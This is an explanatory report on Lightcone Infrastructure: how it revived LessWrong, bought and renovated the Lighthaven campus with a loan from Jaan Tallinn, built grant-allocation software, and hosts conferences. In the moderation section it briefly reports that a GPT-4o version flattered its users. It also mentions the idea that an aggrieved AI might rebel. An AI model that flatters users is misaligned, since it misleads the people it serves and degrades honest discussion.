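# Lightcone Infrastructure and the Lighthaven Campus in Berkeley

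## How the LessWrong team came to own a campus in Berkeley

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It runs LessWrong, a public web forum for essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence, and owns Lighthaven, a campus on the site of a former hotel where rationalists and AI safety researchers hold conferences and training programmes. Oliver Habryka founded the Lightcone team in 2017 and still leads it. The team's first job was to repair LessWrong, which was failing, and it bought the hotel five years later.

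The rationalist community formed around LessWrong and related blogs, among people who wanted to improve their reasoning. Many of them worry that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control of its future. The community overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Some effective altruists, called longtermists, give most weight to the distant future. In the San Francisco Bay Area, they and the rationalists share many funders and workplaces.

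### A failing website and a new name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, founded LessWrong in 2009. According to Habryka's application for donations on Manifund, a funding website for charitable projects, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped maintaining the site around 2012, and by 2016 it had about a quarter of its peak activity. Habryka blames outdated software and a shortage of moderators. The site had also lost its two best-known writers, Yudkowsky to fan fiction and Scott Alexander to his own blog, Slate Star Codex.

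In 2017 Habryka decided to write forum software from scratch, and "LessWrong 2.0" opened late that year with a small full-time team. The team had no charity of its own and worked under the fiscal sponsorship of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives a project's donations, employs its staff and reports its accounts to the tax authorities. This arrangement later made it hard for outsiders to work out who owned the campus.

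Over the next four years the team took on work that had little to do with the website. It wrote grant-making software for Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype and a large donor to AI safety, helped to build a forum for effective altruists, and ran meetups and retreats. In October 2021 Habryka announced a new name in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* The old name had become confusing. Colleagues laughed at one meeting when Habryka said that LessWrong had to decide what the LessWrong team should treat as LessWrong's priority.

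In physics, the light cone of an event is the region of space and time that a light signal from the event could reach, and so the limit of what the event can affect. Habryka chose it as a symbol of what humanity could still do with the billions of galaxies within its reach. Under the new structure, one team kept running the website and another was to build a "campus". Habryka invited applications from anyone who wanted to help create one for 1,000 people. Salaries started at $150,000, under a policy of paying 30% less than industry.

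Lightcone legally separated from CFAR later. In the Manifund application, Habryka describes a new charity that would replace the sponsorship. Many of the staff would move to it, and others would work for it on contract from CFAR, at least at first. A company named Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. existed by May 2024, and by late 2025 the organisation described itself as a registered charity.

### The Lightcone Offices

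The team of web developers wanted a campus because users kept telling them in interviews that finding collaborators and getting detailed feedback were bigger obstacles than anything a new website feature could fix, Habryka writes in the November 2024 fundraising post *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. The pandemic lockdowns were also ending, and people were free to choose new places to work.

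The first attempt was a rented office, which opened in August 2021. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace give that month in their closing notice, *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Habryka dated the office to "2022 and early 2023" in a funding appeal, but the renaming announcement of October 2021 already mentions an office in the Bay Area.

The team took space in a WeWork, a building of serviced offices, and had it running within three weeks. FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured made it their main workplace. Independent researchers also worked there, as did participants in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. People and organisations had to apply to join. Around 100 people had more or less permanent access, and Habryka estimates that 500 to 600 used the space at some point, including guests and partygoers. Residents got food and support from a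 dedicated operations team, and Lightcone ran fellowships there.

The offices cost about $70,000 a month in rent, $35,000 in food and drink, and $5,000 in contractors' time. Staff time added some $75,000 a year, bringing the total to roughly $1.4 million a year. Habryka and Pace concede that the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be. They had started in a WeWork to test whether anyone wanted an office, then spent a year looking for a permanent home while keeping the option to leave on two months' notice.

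On 26 January 2023, Pace announced that the office would close, with 24 March as its last day. The original plan had been to move it into the newly bought hotel, but Habryka dropped that plan too because he no longer trusted the community the office served.

An office like this amplifies its occupants' work, so its value depends on whether that work does good. Habryka had assumed that the EA, rationalist and AI safety world was "roughly on track", so that giving it more resources was among the best things to do, but he had stopped believing this. One reason was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 and whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruism. Habryka thought FTX's dishonesty was not far from the community's ordinary habits. He also thought that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI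 and Anthropic, and so had helped speed up the technology they feared. A lot of research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) looked to him suspiciously like research on making them more powerful.

He had written some of this down in October 2022, before FTX fell, so it was not only a reaction to the scandal. He also criticized himself. He feared that founding the offices had helped entrench a social hierarchy, and he regretted giving in to pressure to keep out interesting people who were slightly awkward. He presented all this as one insider's impressions, and even suspected that part of his gloom was the resentment people commonly feel when their social circle becomes professional and loses what they liked about it.

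Pace's reasons were more practical. He would have to spend at least a fifth of his week in an office to know how it was working, and two sites would stretch the team. An office also leaves little room for experiment, because the host has promised people desks and has to stay out of their way. He had hoped that residents would start projects together, but few did, except those who already knew each other well. Over the previous year he had mostly admitted people because they were in good standing with the big funders and organisations, and he no longer thought that was a good test. Still, his interviews with the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other people before the announcement had made him more hopeful about community buildings. He wanted "something like an ongoing festival" instead, with workshops and retreats for different audiences and perhaps a small office attached.

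A reader of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* later asked how the team could regret the offices in early 2023 yet make Lighthaven a priority two years later. Habryka replied that Lighthaven mainly hosts programmes and charges most of its users, which leads to less flattery and fewer odd incentives. Only 10 to 20 people work there permanently, including his own staff. These differences are real, but some of the offices' users also came to Lighthaven. MATS, whose participants had worked from the offices, brought three cohorts to Lighthaven soon after it opened.

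### The purchase and the loan

By the time of Pace's announcement, Lightcone had owned the hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, for almost three months. It had about 40 rooms spread over several buildings in Berkeley. Talks about buying it ran through 2022, and FTX's charitable foundation took part. According to the complaint that FTX's bankruptcy managers later filed, the sale closed on or about 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The price was $16.5 million.

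Nearly all the money came from Tallinn. The complaint describes a $20 million loan from Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company that he owns, with $16.5 million for the purchase and $3.5 million for renovation and repairs. When a commenter asked Habryka in 2023 *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, he listed a $16.5 million loan for the property and a $3.3 million construction loan, both from Tallinn. In *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, a forum user who had found the company in Alameda County's property records asked why Lightcone had not borrowed from a more ordinary lender, and got no reply.

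Slimrock holds a deed of trust on the property, a form of security common in California that works much like a mortgage. The borrower owns the building and can use it freely while it keeps up the payments. If it stops paying, the lender can force a sale and recover what it is owed from the proceeds. Slimrock also has an assignment of rents, which lets a lender collect the property's income if the borrower defaults.

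Lightcone pays 5% interest, or $1 million a year, on a debt of $20 million. The payments do not reduce the debt, so Lightcone gains equity only if the property rises in value. Habryka told a commenter that Lightcone owed Tallinn "~$16MM-or-a-hotel".

Tallinn carries much of the risk. Habryka has guessed that an ordinary hotel buyer would pay only about $15 million, because they would tear out most of the improvements. He values the site at $20 million only as a working conference venue. If the lower figure is right, a forced sale would leave Slimrock short by a quarter of its loan. Habryka also estimated that Tallinn had been earning 10% to 20% a year on other investments.

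The team's first reason for buying was financial. In 2023 Habryka estimated that owning the inn cost about $1.15 million a year, while Lightcone had been paying $1.2 million a year for two WeWork floors of 14,000 square feet. The inn had 20,000 square feet indoors, plus gardens. His estimate assumed that the property, worth some $19 million, would gain 5% a year in value, offsetting the interest. The remaining costs were $700,000 a year for upkeep and $3.5 million, spread over seven years, for building work that added nothing to the property's value.

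A commenter who had recently looked for offices in Berkeley objected that WeWork charges a premium for short-term, serviced space. An ordinary long lease on 20,000 square feet was advertised at $780,000 to $900,000 a year. Habryka accepted that this was also a reasonable comparison, though it left out utilities and services. The comparison depends more on the assumption about property prices than on which rent is used. On his figures, owning the inn costs about $2.1 million a year if the property doesn't appreciate, well above both rents. He has since said that the purchase looks sensible in hindsight, but that nobody would have been willing to fund it beforehand without FTX money around.

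### Who owns the property

The charity holds the buildings through a limited liability company (LLC). When FTX's managers sued in May 2024, they named CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. and Lightcone Rose Garden LLC as separate defendants (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). The news site Protos reported in *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue*, based on the court filings, that the property is held by Lightcone Rose Garden, which CFAR owns. CFAR's tax filings for 2022, 2023 and 2024 are consistent with this, because CFAR counted the real estate and the debt as its own.

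A June 2026 LessWrong post on Lighthaven's economics gives a different chain of ownership, which does not include CFAR. In that account, Lightcone Infrastructure owns Lighthaven LLC, which owns the property.

Both accounts could be correct, each for a different time. Lightcone was legally part of CFAR when it bought the inn, so the property belonged on CFAR's books and would have moved to the new charity some time after the two separated. The transfer seems to have come late, since CFAR still reported the property in its tax filings for 2024, when Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. already existed. It is less clear whether Lighthaven LLC is the old company under a new name or a successor to it.

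Habryka has added to the confusion by saying that one of Tallinn's companies owns all of the equity in Lighthaven. As a statement about legal title, this contradicts both chains of ownership. It makes sense as a loose statement about value, because when a loan is as large as the property is worth, all the proceeds of a sale would go to the lender.

### Turning a hotel into Lighthaven

Habryka described the inn as "extremely run-down" when Lightcone took it over. The mould and water damage were far more extensive than he had expected and pushed the cost to the upper end of his estimates. The work took about a year. Habryka puts the cost at approximately $6 million, but elsewhere he has given a total of $7 million to $8 million. The larger figure includes $1.2 million that Lightcone spent on a neighbouring building, which accounts for most of the difference. The construction loan covered roughly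 half of the work, and donors paid for most of the rest.

The same people who had built the website ran the building project. Habryka hires generalists and expects them to move between roles, and he considers the renovation proof that this policy works.

The campus has about 20,000 square feet of interior space and, according to Habryka in 2023, another 10,000 outdoors. The names of its seven buildings run alphabetically from A to G.

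| Building | Bedrooms | Other space |
|---|---|---|
| Atrium | 7 | Common room |
| Bayes House | 9 | Sessions of up to 60 people; gardens for more than 200 |
| Cottage | 4 | |
| Den | 4 | 7 offices or event rooms |
| Extension | Up to 4 | Session room for 60; gym |
| Farmhouse | | Common room, gardens, outdoor bar |
| Guesthouse (a block away) | 10 | |

Having several buildings solved a problem Lightcone had faced at its offices. Whenever it ran a programme for newcomers there, established researchers complained of feeling overwhelmed, and some newcomers idolised them. In the Manifund application, Habryka argues that separate houses around a shared courtyard work better than the floors of an office block, where the two groups would never meet, or a single open floor, where they could not get away from each other. He says the team found no other venue in Berkeley with this layout.

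Habryka wanted Lighthaven's spaces to encourage conversations among two to six people, with some privacy, while still making it easy to find anyone. At an ordinary conference, people talk standing in the hallways, where nothing limits the size of a group and it can grow to 20 or more. Lighthaven has many nooks, indoors and out, that become uncomfortable beyond about eight people, so larger groups break up. Habryka credits the architect Christopher Alexander, whose book *A Pattern Language* collects rules of thumb for designing rooms, houses and towns.

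Lighthaven opened for general bookings in 2023, charging roughly $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats and conferences and $25 to $75 per person for parties. Groups whose work the team thought was good for the world could ask for a large discount or free use of the venue.

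## The forum, the websites and the grant-making software

Lightcone kept running LessWrong while it renovated the hotel. It also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, on the same software. The EA Forum, which the Centre for Effective Altruism operates, uses much of the same code. Lightcone also designs websites for other people's reports and books, and writes software that helps donors decide where to give.

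### Running LessWrong

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong and submit a post. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total, called karma, affects how prominently a post appears. Votes from users with a lot of karma count for more. On comments, readers can vote separately on quality and on agreement, so they can upvote a well-argued comment even if they think it is wrong. Moderators check new users' first contributions and reject those that don't meet the site's standards.

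That last job grew much harder in 2025. Habryka said late that year that the volume of new content had more than tripled, and that much of it broke the site's policy on AI-written text. Chatbots were recommending LessWrong as a good place to discuss AI, which brought in hundreds or thousands of visitors a day, but they were also writing essays for people to submit. Rejections jumped in March 2025, which Habryka blames on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was notorious for flattering its users. The moderators can't simply reject all the submissions, because some of the newcomers might become good contributors.

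Lightcone responded with automatic detectors for AI-written text and a new screen for moderators, modelled on a fast email program. Habryka estimates that the new screen cut processing time by about 40%. If submissions tripled and each took 40% less time, the moderators still had about 80% more work than before.

The team also rebuilt much of the site's code, which had become so tangled that AI coding assistants struggled to navigate it. Pages now load faster, but the job took about eight months of staff time and divided the team. A new front-page feed that mixes recent and old posts has replaced a plain list of the latest comments. Habryka, who reads the site for about two hours a day, thinks the feed still shows him too many old posts.

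LessWrong had 4.2 million users and 22 million page views in 2025, not counting the last weeks of the year. Its growth rate is less clear. According to Habryka, the number of visitors almost doubled compared with previous years, and sessions and views rose by about 65%. A year earlier, however, he had put annual traffic at around 3 million users and 20 million views, which would mean that users grew by 40% and views by only 10%. The older figures may have been imprecise, because he gave them in a rough calculation of what the site could earn from advertising. He estimated about $40,000 a year, while the site cost more than $1 million to run.

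### Evidence that the forum matters

Habryka bases his case for LessWrong partly on who reads it. He thinks its ideas have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of these five big AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. He also quotes Matt Clifford, who chairs a British government research agency and helped prepare an international AI summit. Clifford was struck that people he met in China categorized AI risks in much the same way as a LessWrong writer might, but he said he didn't know how much of this was due to LessWrong.

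It is unclear whether influence on AI companies is good. One reason Habryka closed the Lightcone Offices in 2023 was that people worried about AI had helped to found those companies. He also finds it hard to tell whether the forum makes its readers think better. His main evidence that it does is LessWrong's early interest in deep learning, cryptocurrency and the COVID-19 pandemic. Those were good calls, but they don't show how often the forum got excited about things that came to nothing.

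Better evidence comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It surveyed about 200 people in 2020 and about 350 in 2023 whose work on AI safety and other global risks it considered especially promising, and asked which organisations, programmes and people had drawn them into the field or made them more effective.

Open Philanthropy converted the 2020 survey answers into "impact points", giving more weight to respondents whose future work it expected to matter more. It then divided each organisation's costs by its points, so a lower figure means better value. In 2023 it asked respondents about a long list of influences and had them pick their top four. Habryka divided the resulting counts by his own estimates of each programme's budget.

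| | Cost per impact point, 2020 | Mentions in 2023 | Mentions per $1 million, Habryka's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC (summer programme for gifted students) | $9 | | |
| LessWrong 2.0 | $46 | 40, excluding Yudkowsky's writing | 6.8, including 15 mentions of Lightcone's other work |
| 80,000 Hours (careers advice) | $88 | 125 | 6.4 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Forum | $223 | | |
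| CFAR | $273 | | |
| University groups | | 90 | 5.0 |
| EA conferences | | 70 | 3.6 |

SPARC's figure understates its cost because it leaves out the value of volunteers' time, and volunteers do most of the work. LessWrong came next, at about half the cost of 80,000 Hours. Habryka's own calculation for 2023 puts Lightcone and 80,000 Hours almost equal. He calls the exercise "an abuse of numbers" and concludes only that Lightcone is competitive with the best programmes by this narrow measure.

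In 2024, Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who had worked on several of its grants to Lightcone, broadly accepted the method. He thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety. But he thought the method could miss harm. Open Philanthropy asked respondents about bad influences, but it had invited people who were doing well in the field, and anyone LessWrong had put off AI safety or led into poor work was unlikely to be among them. Rose also noted that a reader could agree that important discussions happen on LessWrong and still think they would go better somewhere else.

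His other reservation matters more to a donor, who needs to know what the next dollar would add, whereas the survey measures what LessWrong achieved with all its money. Users write most of a forum's content for free, so extra spending may change little. Rose guessed that LessWrong's returns diminish more steeply than those of many other grantees, perhaps by three to ten times, and called this "a very made-up number". If it meant that an extra dollar did a third as much good as an average one, LessWrong's $46 would become $138, well above the average for 80,000 Hours. But Rose also thought that careful interface design could improve online discussion and that LessWrong was very good at it.

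### Websites for other people's work

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake human abilities. The group made the forecasts and wrote the scenario with the blogger Scott Alexander. Lightcone designed and built the website. About 5 million people visited it in 2025, more than visited LessWrong, and the US vice president read the scenario. Habryka puts the cost at roughly $750,000 across both organisations.

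Habryka gives Lightcone about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact and the rest to the AI Futures Project and Alexander. He argues that the design did much to spread the scenario and that no other team could have done it as well. Several groups have since asked Lightcone for similar sites, which suggests that they rate the work highly but doesn't show how many readers a plainer page would have lost. Habryka also says that buying the site's 10 million page views through advertising would have cost $20 million at $2 a click. Counting visitors instead of page views would halve that figure, and neither figure shows whether reading the scenario did people any good. Habryka thinks it probably did, but he doesn't consider that obvious, and in late 2025 he thought powerful AI would arrive later than forecast.

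Lightcone had a smaller part in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book argues that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone. Lightcone worked on the book's website and marketing materials, and tried unsuccessfully to get the publisher to change the cover. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Habryka puts Lightcone's share of the credit at about 7%.

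*Deciding to Win*, an October 2025 report by Simon Bazelon, Lauren Harper Pope and Liam Kerr, used polling and election data to argue that the Democratic Party should moderate its positions and pay more attention to what voters want. Although the report had nothing to do with AI, Lightcone built its website in a week, working through about three nights. Habryka thinks the authors would otherwise have posted a PDF that was hard to read on a phone. He guesses that the site raised the report's impact by 60% to 70%, which he translates into about 35% of the credit.

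Habryka admits that the *Deciding to Win* website was an odd job for Lightcone, and says he took it because the future depends uncomfortably on how well the United States is governed. In *Open Thread 413*, Scott Alexander (2025) asked his readers to donate to Lightcone and wrote that it had designed the site "for some reason". He also credited it with the site for AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices. The team behind *Deciding to Win* asked Habryka to explain in a disclaimer that they had hired Lightcone solely because it could build an excellent website quickly, and that this did not imply "support or endorsement" of its other activities or its philosophical views.

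All three percentages are one man's guesses about his own organisation. They also depend on what would have happened otherwise, so the shares credited to different contributors don't have to add up to 100%. *AI 2027* wouldn't exist without its authors, so by the same reasoning they could claim all of its impact.

### How the S-Process divides money

Lightcone's grant-making software grew out of its work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends donations, largely from Jaan Tallinn. Lightcone built the software with the AI researcher Andrew Critch and others. Its method, the S-Process, combines the judgements of several evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, without requiring them to agree.

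To enter a round, an applicant normally first needs a "speculation grant", a quick early grant from someone to whom SFF has given a small budget, though a recommender can let in an application without one. Every recommender then skims all the applications, and each application is investigated by at least one recommender, who writes notes.

For each organisation, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given what the organisation has already received. The curve usually slopes down, because the first $50,000 may pay for an essential researcher and the next $50,000 for something less urgent. The software calculates the grants from these curves and similar estimates by funders. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, describes the last step as participants taking turns, each time giving to whichever organisation is then worth most to them.

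Suppose a recommender has $100,000 to allocate between two projects. She values the first dollar to project A at 10 points, and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily to zero at $100,000. For project B, the value starts at 6 points and falls steadily to zero at $60,000. The first $40,000 goes to A, whose next dollar is then worth 6 points, the same as B's first. From there both values fall at the same rate, so the remaining $60,000 is worth most if A and B share it equally. A ends with $70,000 and B with $30,000.

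In 2023 Lightcone used the software to run its own funding round, Lightspeed Grants. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, the round had about five evaluators and Tallinn as its main funder. It ran alongside one of SFF's rounds, with different evaluators but similar applicants. Donors have used the software to give away more than $100 million in total. Habryka's best guess is that the software doubled the good this money did, and he is more confident of an improvement of at least 20% to 30%. Nobody has tested this by comparing the grants with those that ordinary grantmakers would have made.

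The number of applications has started to strain the process. Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, says that SFF's 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after the first filter. SFF asks recommenders for about 30 hours, which allows about nine minutes per application. He has sometimes spent several times that and still felt short of time.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone opened the method to other donors in 2026. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) announced a platform of the same name for anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Donors book an introductory call with him, and he wants to see a substantial chance that they will give at least $50,000 in the coming round. They can read all the applications and most of the evaluations before committing any money.

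Habryka expected the first round to distribute about $20 million, within a range of $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was set to give about $5 million. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) offered about $2 million each.

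Individuals, charities and companies can apply by answering four questions: what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and some practical details. They can edit their answers after applying. By default, all funders, evaluators and people with budgets for quick grants can see an application and may show it to outside referees, according to the platform's *Apply* page. The Epistemics Fund, sponsored by the research organisation Ought, also takes applications through the platform, and these enter the main round too, according to its *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* page.

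Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. Funders can rank projects, evaluators or both. A funder might give up to some amount to projects she chose herself, then follow one evaluator's list, and then split the rest between two other evaluators' lists.

When several funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round. If one funder is giving $6 million and another $3 million, they pay $200,000 and $100,000 toward a $300,000 grant that both want. If the smaller funder thinks the project should get only $150,000, they split the first $150,000 into $100,000 and $50,000, and the larger funder pays the remaining $150,000 alone.

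The rule deals with an old problem in charity, in which a donor may wait for someone else to pay for a project so that she can spend her money on something only she cares about. It doesn't remove this temptation entirely. In the first example, the larger funder could save $200,000 by pretending not to want the project, if the other funder would pay for all of it. But funders can see one another's rankings by default, and whenever one changes an allocation, the others can change theirs too. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system only in ways that everyone would notice.

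Once every funder has approved the result, they have two months to pay. If a funder fails to pay, Lightcone bars them from future rounds. For urgent cases, a donor can give someone a budget to make grants immediately. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 of the round's grant to the project refills the budget.

Donors pay 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. Very large donors get discounts. Lightcone's share covers contracts, payments and checks on recipients, and donors owe it even if they send the money themselves.

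Habryka expected most of the first round's money to go to reducing the dangers of AI, but he also noted that Tallinn's earlier giving had ranged from longevity research to a campaign for the legal rights of rivers. By mid-November 2026 the funders had decided on the first round's grants, and a report on them was available on the Lightcone Commons website.

### Conflicts of interest

Lightcone now runs a forum where many AI safety researchers publish and a platform where many of them apply for money. Habryka decides who may become an evaluator on the platform, apart from those whom funders bring with them, and he is an evaluator himself. He also has ties to two of the first round's funders, because he helps manage the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund has been a Lightcone programme since 2025. Tallinn, the round's largest funder, lent Lightcone the money for Lighthaven.

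Habryka wrote in 2024 that building a funding system that pays its own builders was "ripe with potential concerns about corruption and bad incentives", and that he had therefore not felt comfortable applying to programmes like Lightspeed Grants. Others could still recommend Lightcone on the new platform, because its rules let evaluators recommend any organisation and no one can veto another funder's grant.

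He presents that openness as the main safeguard. Donors keep control of their money, can bring their own evaluators and can leave at any time. He also plans to publish the code so that others can run a rival copy. These measures protect donors better than applicants, because applicants can't leave as easily if much of the field's money moves to one platform.

Lightcone's staff may have the most influence at the start, when they read each application and give it one to five stars. Unlike SFF's recommenders, evaluators on Lightcone Commons don't have to look at every application. This eases the overload that Mowshowitz described, but evaluators may never look at a project with low ratings. One reader of the announcement asked whether the staff would in effect be evaluating applications before the evaluators saw them.

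The fees also give Lightcone a reason to want more money to pass through the platform. Before discounts and costs, the full 3% fee on a $20 million round would bring in $600,000. Four such rounds a year would bring in $2.4 million, more than the roughly $2 million in donations that Lightcone said it needed for 2026. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article saw a risk that grant-seekers would come to rely on a platform whose owner often seemed close to bankruptcy.

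In November 2026, Nathan Young wrote in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026) that the field might be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting" like that of 2022. In regranting, a donor gives other people budgets to award as they see fit, as FTX's charitable fund did before the exchange collapsed. Young asked what Lightcone Commons could do or fund to make regranting go better this time, and said he would like someone to apply for money to set up a system for reporting misconduct. Austin Chen replied that AI safety needed a kind of court, whose findings about people accused of misconduct could guide event organisers and admissions committees.

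## Events and AI safety programmes at Lighthaven

Outside groups organise almost all of the events at Lighthaven. Lightcone rents them the campus and provides some help running the events. In 2025, its busiest year up to then, Lightcone organised only two events itself, LessOnline (a conference for bloggers) and Inkhaven (a month-long writing residency). The others ranged from private retreats to open evenings. One Tuesday that September, readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, held their Berkeley meetup there, usually the blog's biggest. Alexander's notice, *Berkeley Meetup This Tuesday*, invited anyone who wanted to come, even people who felt awkward about it.

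### How Lighthaven sets its prices

In 2024 Lightcone agreed prices with many organisations it already knew by splitting the benefit of each booking equally. The client estimated the most it would pay before preferring its next-best option, and Lightcone estimated the extra cost of hosting the event. The price was halfway between the two.

Suppose a training programme would cost Lighthaven an extra $60,000 to host, and the organisers would pay up to $120,000 before going elsewhere. At a price of $90,000, the organisers pay $30,000 less than the venue is worth to them, and Lighthaven earns $30,000 more than it spends on hosting the programme.

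The rule depends on trust, because clients can lower the price by understating what the venue is worth to them. If these organisers had said $100,000, they would have paid $80,000 and saved $10,000. That may be why Lightcone used the rule with groups it had dealt with before.

Habryka also uses the rule to estimate whether the campus is worth its cost. On average, organisers said they valued Lighthaven at about twice its marginal cost. As in the example, that makes the value a third higher than the price. He applied this ratio to all of the roughly $3.1 million in event revenue he expected for 2025, and concluded that clients got about $4.1 million in value. Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million that year, including interest on its debt.

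This calculation assumes that clients who didn't negotiate in this way gained just as much. The true value is higher if clients understated what they would pay, and Habryka says many raised their estimates after their events. But the calculation measures only what Lighthaven is worth to its clients. Habryka accepts that it gives donors a reason to support the venue only if they think the clients' work deserves support.

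### LessOnline

Lightcone has held LessOnline every year since 2024 so that people who read one another's blogs can meet. Attendees lead many of the sessions. Regulars include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, along with writers from outside the rationalist community, such as the economist Scott Sumner. Habryka says the event led the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to decide he was a rationalist.

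The first conference only just broke even, after what Habryka calls some basic mistakes. In 2025 more than 600 people came, and Lightcone made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000 with about half as much work from its core staff. The 360 people who filled in the feedback form rated the conference 8.5 on average and the venue 9.1. The event's net promoter score, which is the percentage of people very likely to recommend it minus the percentage unlikely to, was 37. More than a third of those who came didn't fill in the form, and they may have enjoyed it less.

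AI dominated the 2025 conference, according to *Notes from LessOnline 2025*, by a biologist who was there to talk about growing human eggs from stem cells. He guessed that 80% of attendees worked in software and that 80% of those, or almost two-thirds of the conference, worked on AI. People often asked one another how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a talk on the scenario. When the biologist asked him what the most important thing to work on was apart from AI, Kokotajlo suggested prediction markets, because they would help to predict AI. The conference also had plenty for biologists, including a talk on engineering bacteria to grow on Mars.

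The mood was darker the next year. *LessOnline 2026*, another attendee's account, describes people from the leading AI companies having dinner with hedge fund founders, and conversations about AI never more than five feet away. Worry about the speed of AI development outweighed excitement, and the author left with a stronger sense of foreboding than after any earlier event. The author also donated $500 to the politician Alex Bores after a session on why his campaign mattered for AI. But the account also lists conversations about Mormons' love of sugar, lucid dreaming and whether to pat people on the back when hugging them.

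### Inkhaven

For Inkhaven, 41 writers paid to live at Lighthaven throughout November 2025. Each had to publish a post every day or go home. Alexander's *Open Thread 406* explained this rule and linked to a prediction market on how many would fail. With help from sponsors, the programme nearly covered its costs, including staff time and use of the campus. Most residents said they would like to come back.

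Habryka considers Inkhaven the first programme that really benefited from Lightcone's running both a publishing platform and a campus. The residents wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. Their posts received 50 karma on average, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's, and they wrote 11 of the 20 posts with the most karma. By Habryka's figures, about 5.2% of the residents' posts reached the top 20, compared with 1.7% of the rest. An Inkhaven post was therefore about three times as likely as any other to reach the top 20, although Habryka says it was about twice as likely.

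He takes the karma as evidence that the residents' posts were better on average, despite the daily deadline. But 41 people writing every day for 30 days would produce 1,230 posts, about six times as many as appeared on LessWrong. If the residents mostly put their best work on the forum, the average is weak evidence of what daily writing produces. A few very popular posts can also raise an average a lot. Karma measures what LessWrong's users like, and it gives more weight to the votes of established users, some of whom would have known the residents or been following the programme. It doesn't measure whether a post is true or will be remembered a year later.

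One reader thought Inkhaven had improved the forum in a way that karma doesn't measure. He wrote that the front page had felt "corporate" in September, with most of the interesting discussion in short, informal notes. By the end of November, the forum covered a much wider range of topics and the discussion had moved back to full posts.

### AI safety programmes and conferences

The training programme MATS, one of Lighthaven's first big customers, paid well over $100,000 to use two and a half buildings for two months. A Lightcone team member pointed this out to a potential donor who worried that donations to Lightcone would in effect subsidise MATS.

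Researchers have also used the campus for shorter meetings. The Alignment Forum's *Lighthaven* entry links to the announcement of ILIAD, a conference on the theory of AI alignment whose organisers included Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. Theorists in this field use mathematics to study how learning systems and agents behave, so that they can reason about AI systems more capable than any they can test.

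Eleos AI, a research nonprofit, has held two conferences at Lighthaven on whether AI systems could be conscious and what people would owe them if they were. Transformer's *The very hard problem of AI consciousness* reports that the first was on the weekend before Thanksgiving in 2025. The Inkhaven residents were living on the campus at the time. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and rationalists spent the three-day conference debating the nature of minds and machines.

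Nearly 300 people attended the second, in mid-September 2026. Ford (2026) reports in *What should AI be to us?* that nobody in an informal poll at the opening session denied that current AI systems might have subjective experiences, though people who think the idea is absurd were unlikely to attend. The researchers were no closer than a year earlier to knowing whether a mind needs a biological body. But fewer of them were preoccupied with how to measure consciousness, and more were asking whether AI systems should be people's tools, servants, children or successors.

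The subject overlaps with AI safety. Some researchers think treating AI systems well is a sensible precaution, because a system with no grievance has less reason to rebel. Ford notes that others think the only safe course is not to build such beings at all.

Lighthaven also has a few longer-term residents. In 2024 Habryka hoped to build an "FHI of the West", named after the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that closed that year. When a reader asked about the plan in late 2025, he said he was still thinking about it, but that "FHI of the West" was probably the wrong way to describe what he wanted. Another reader thought it was already happening slowly, because several resident scholars were working at Lighthaven and some writers had used a stay there as a first step towards moving to the Bay Area.

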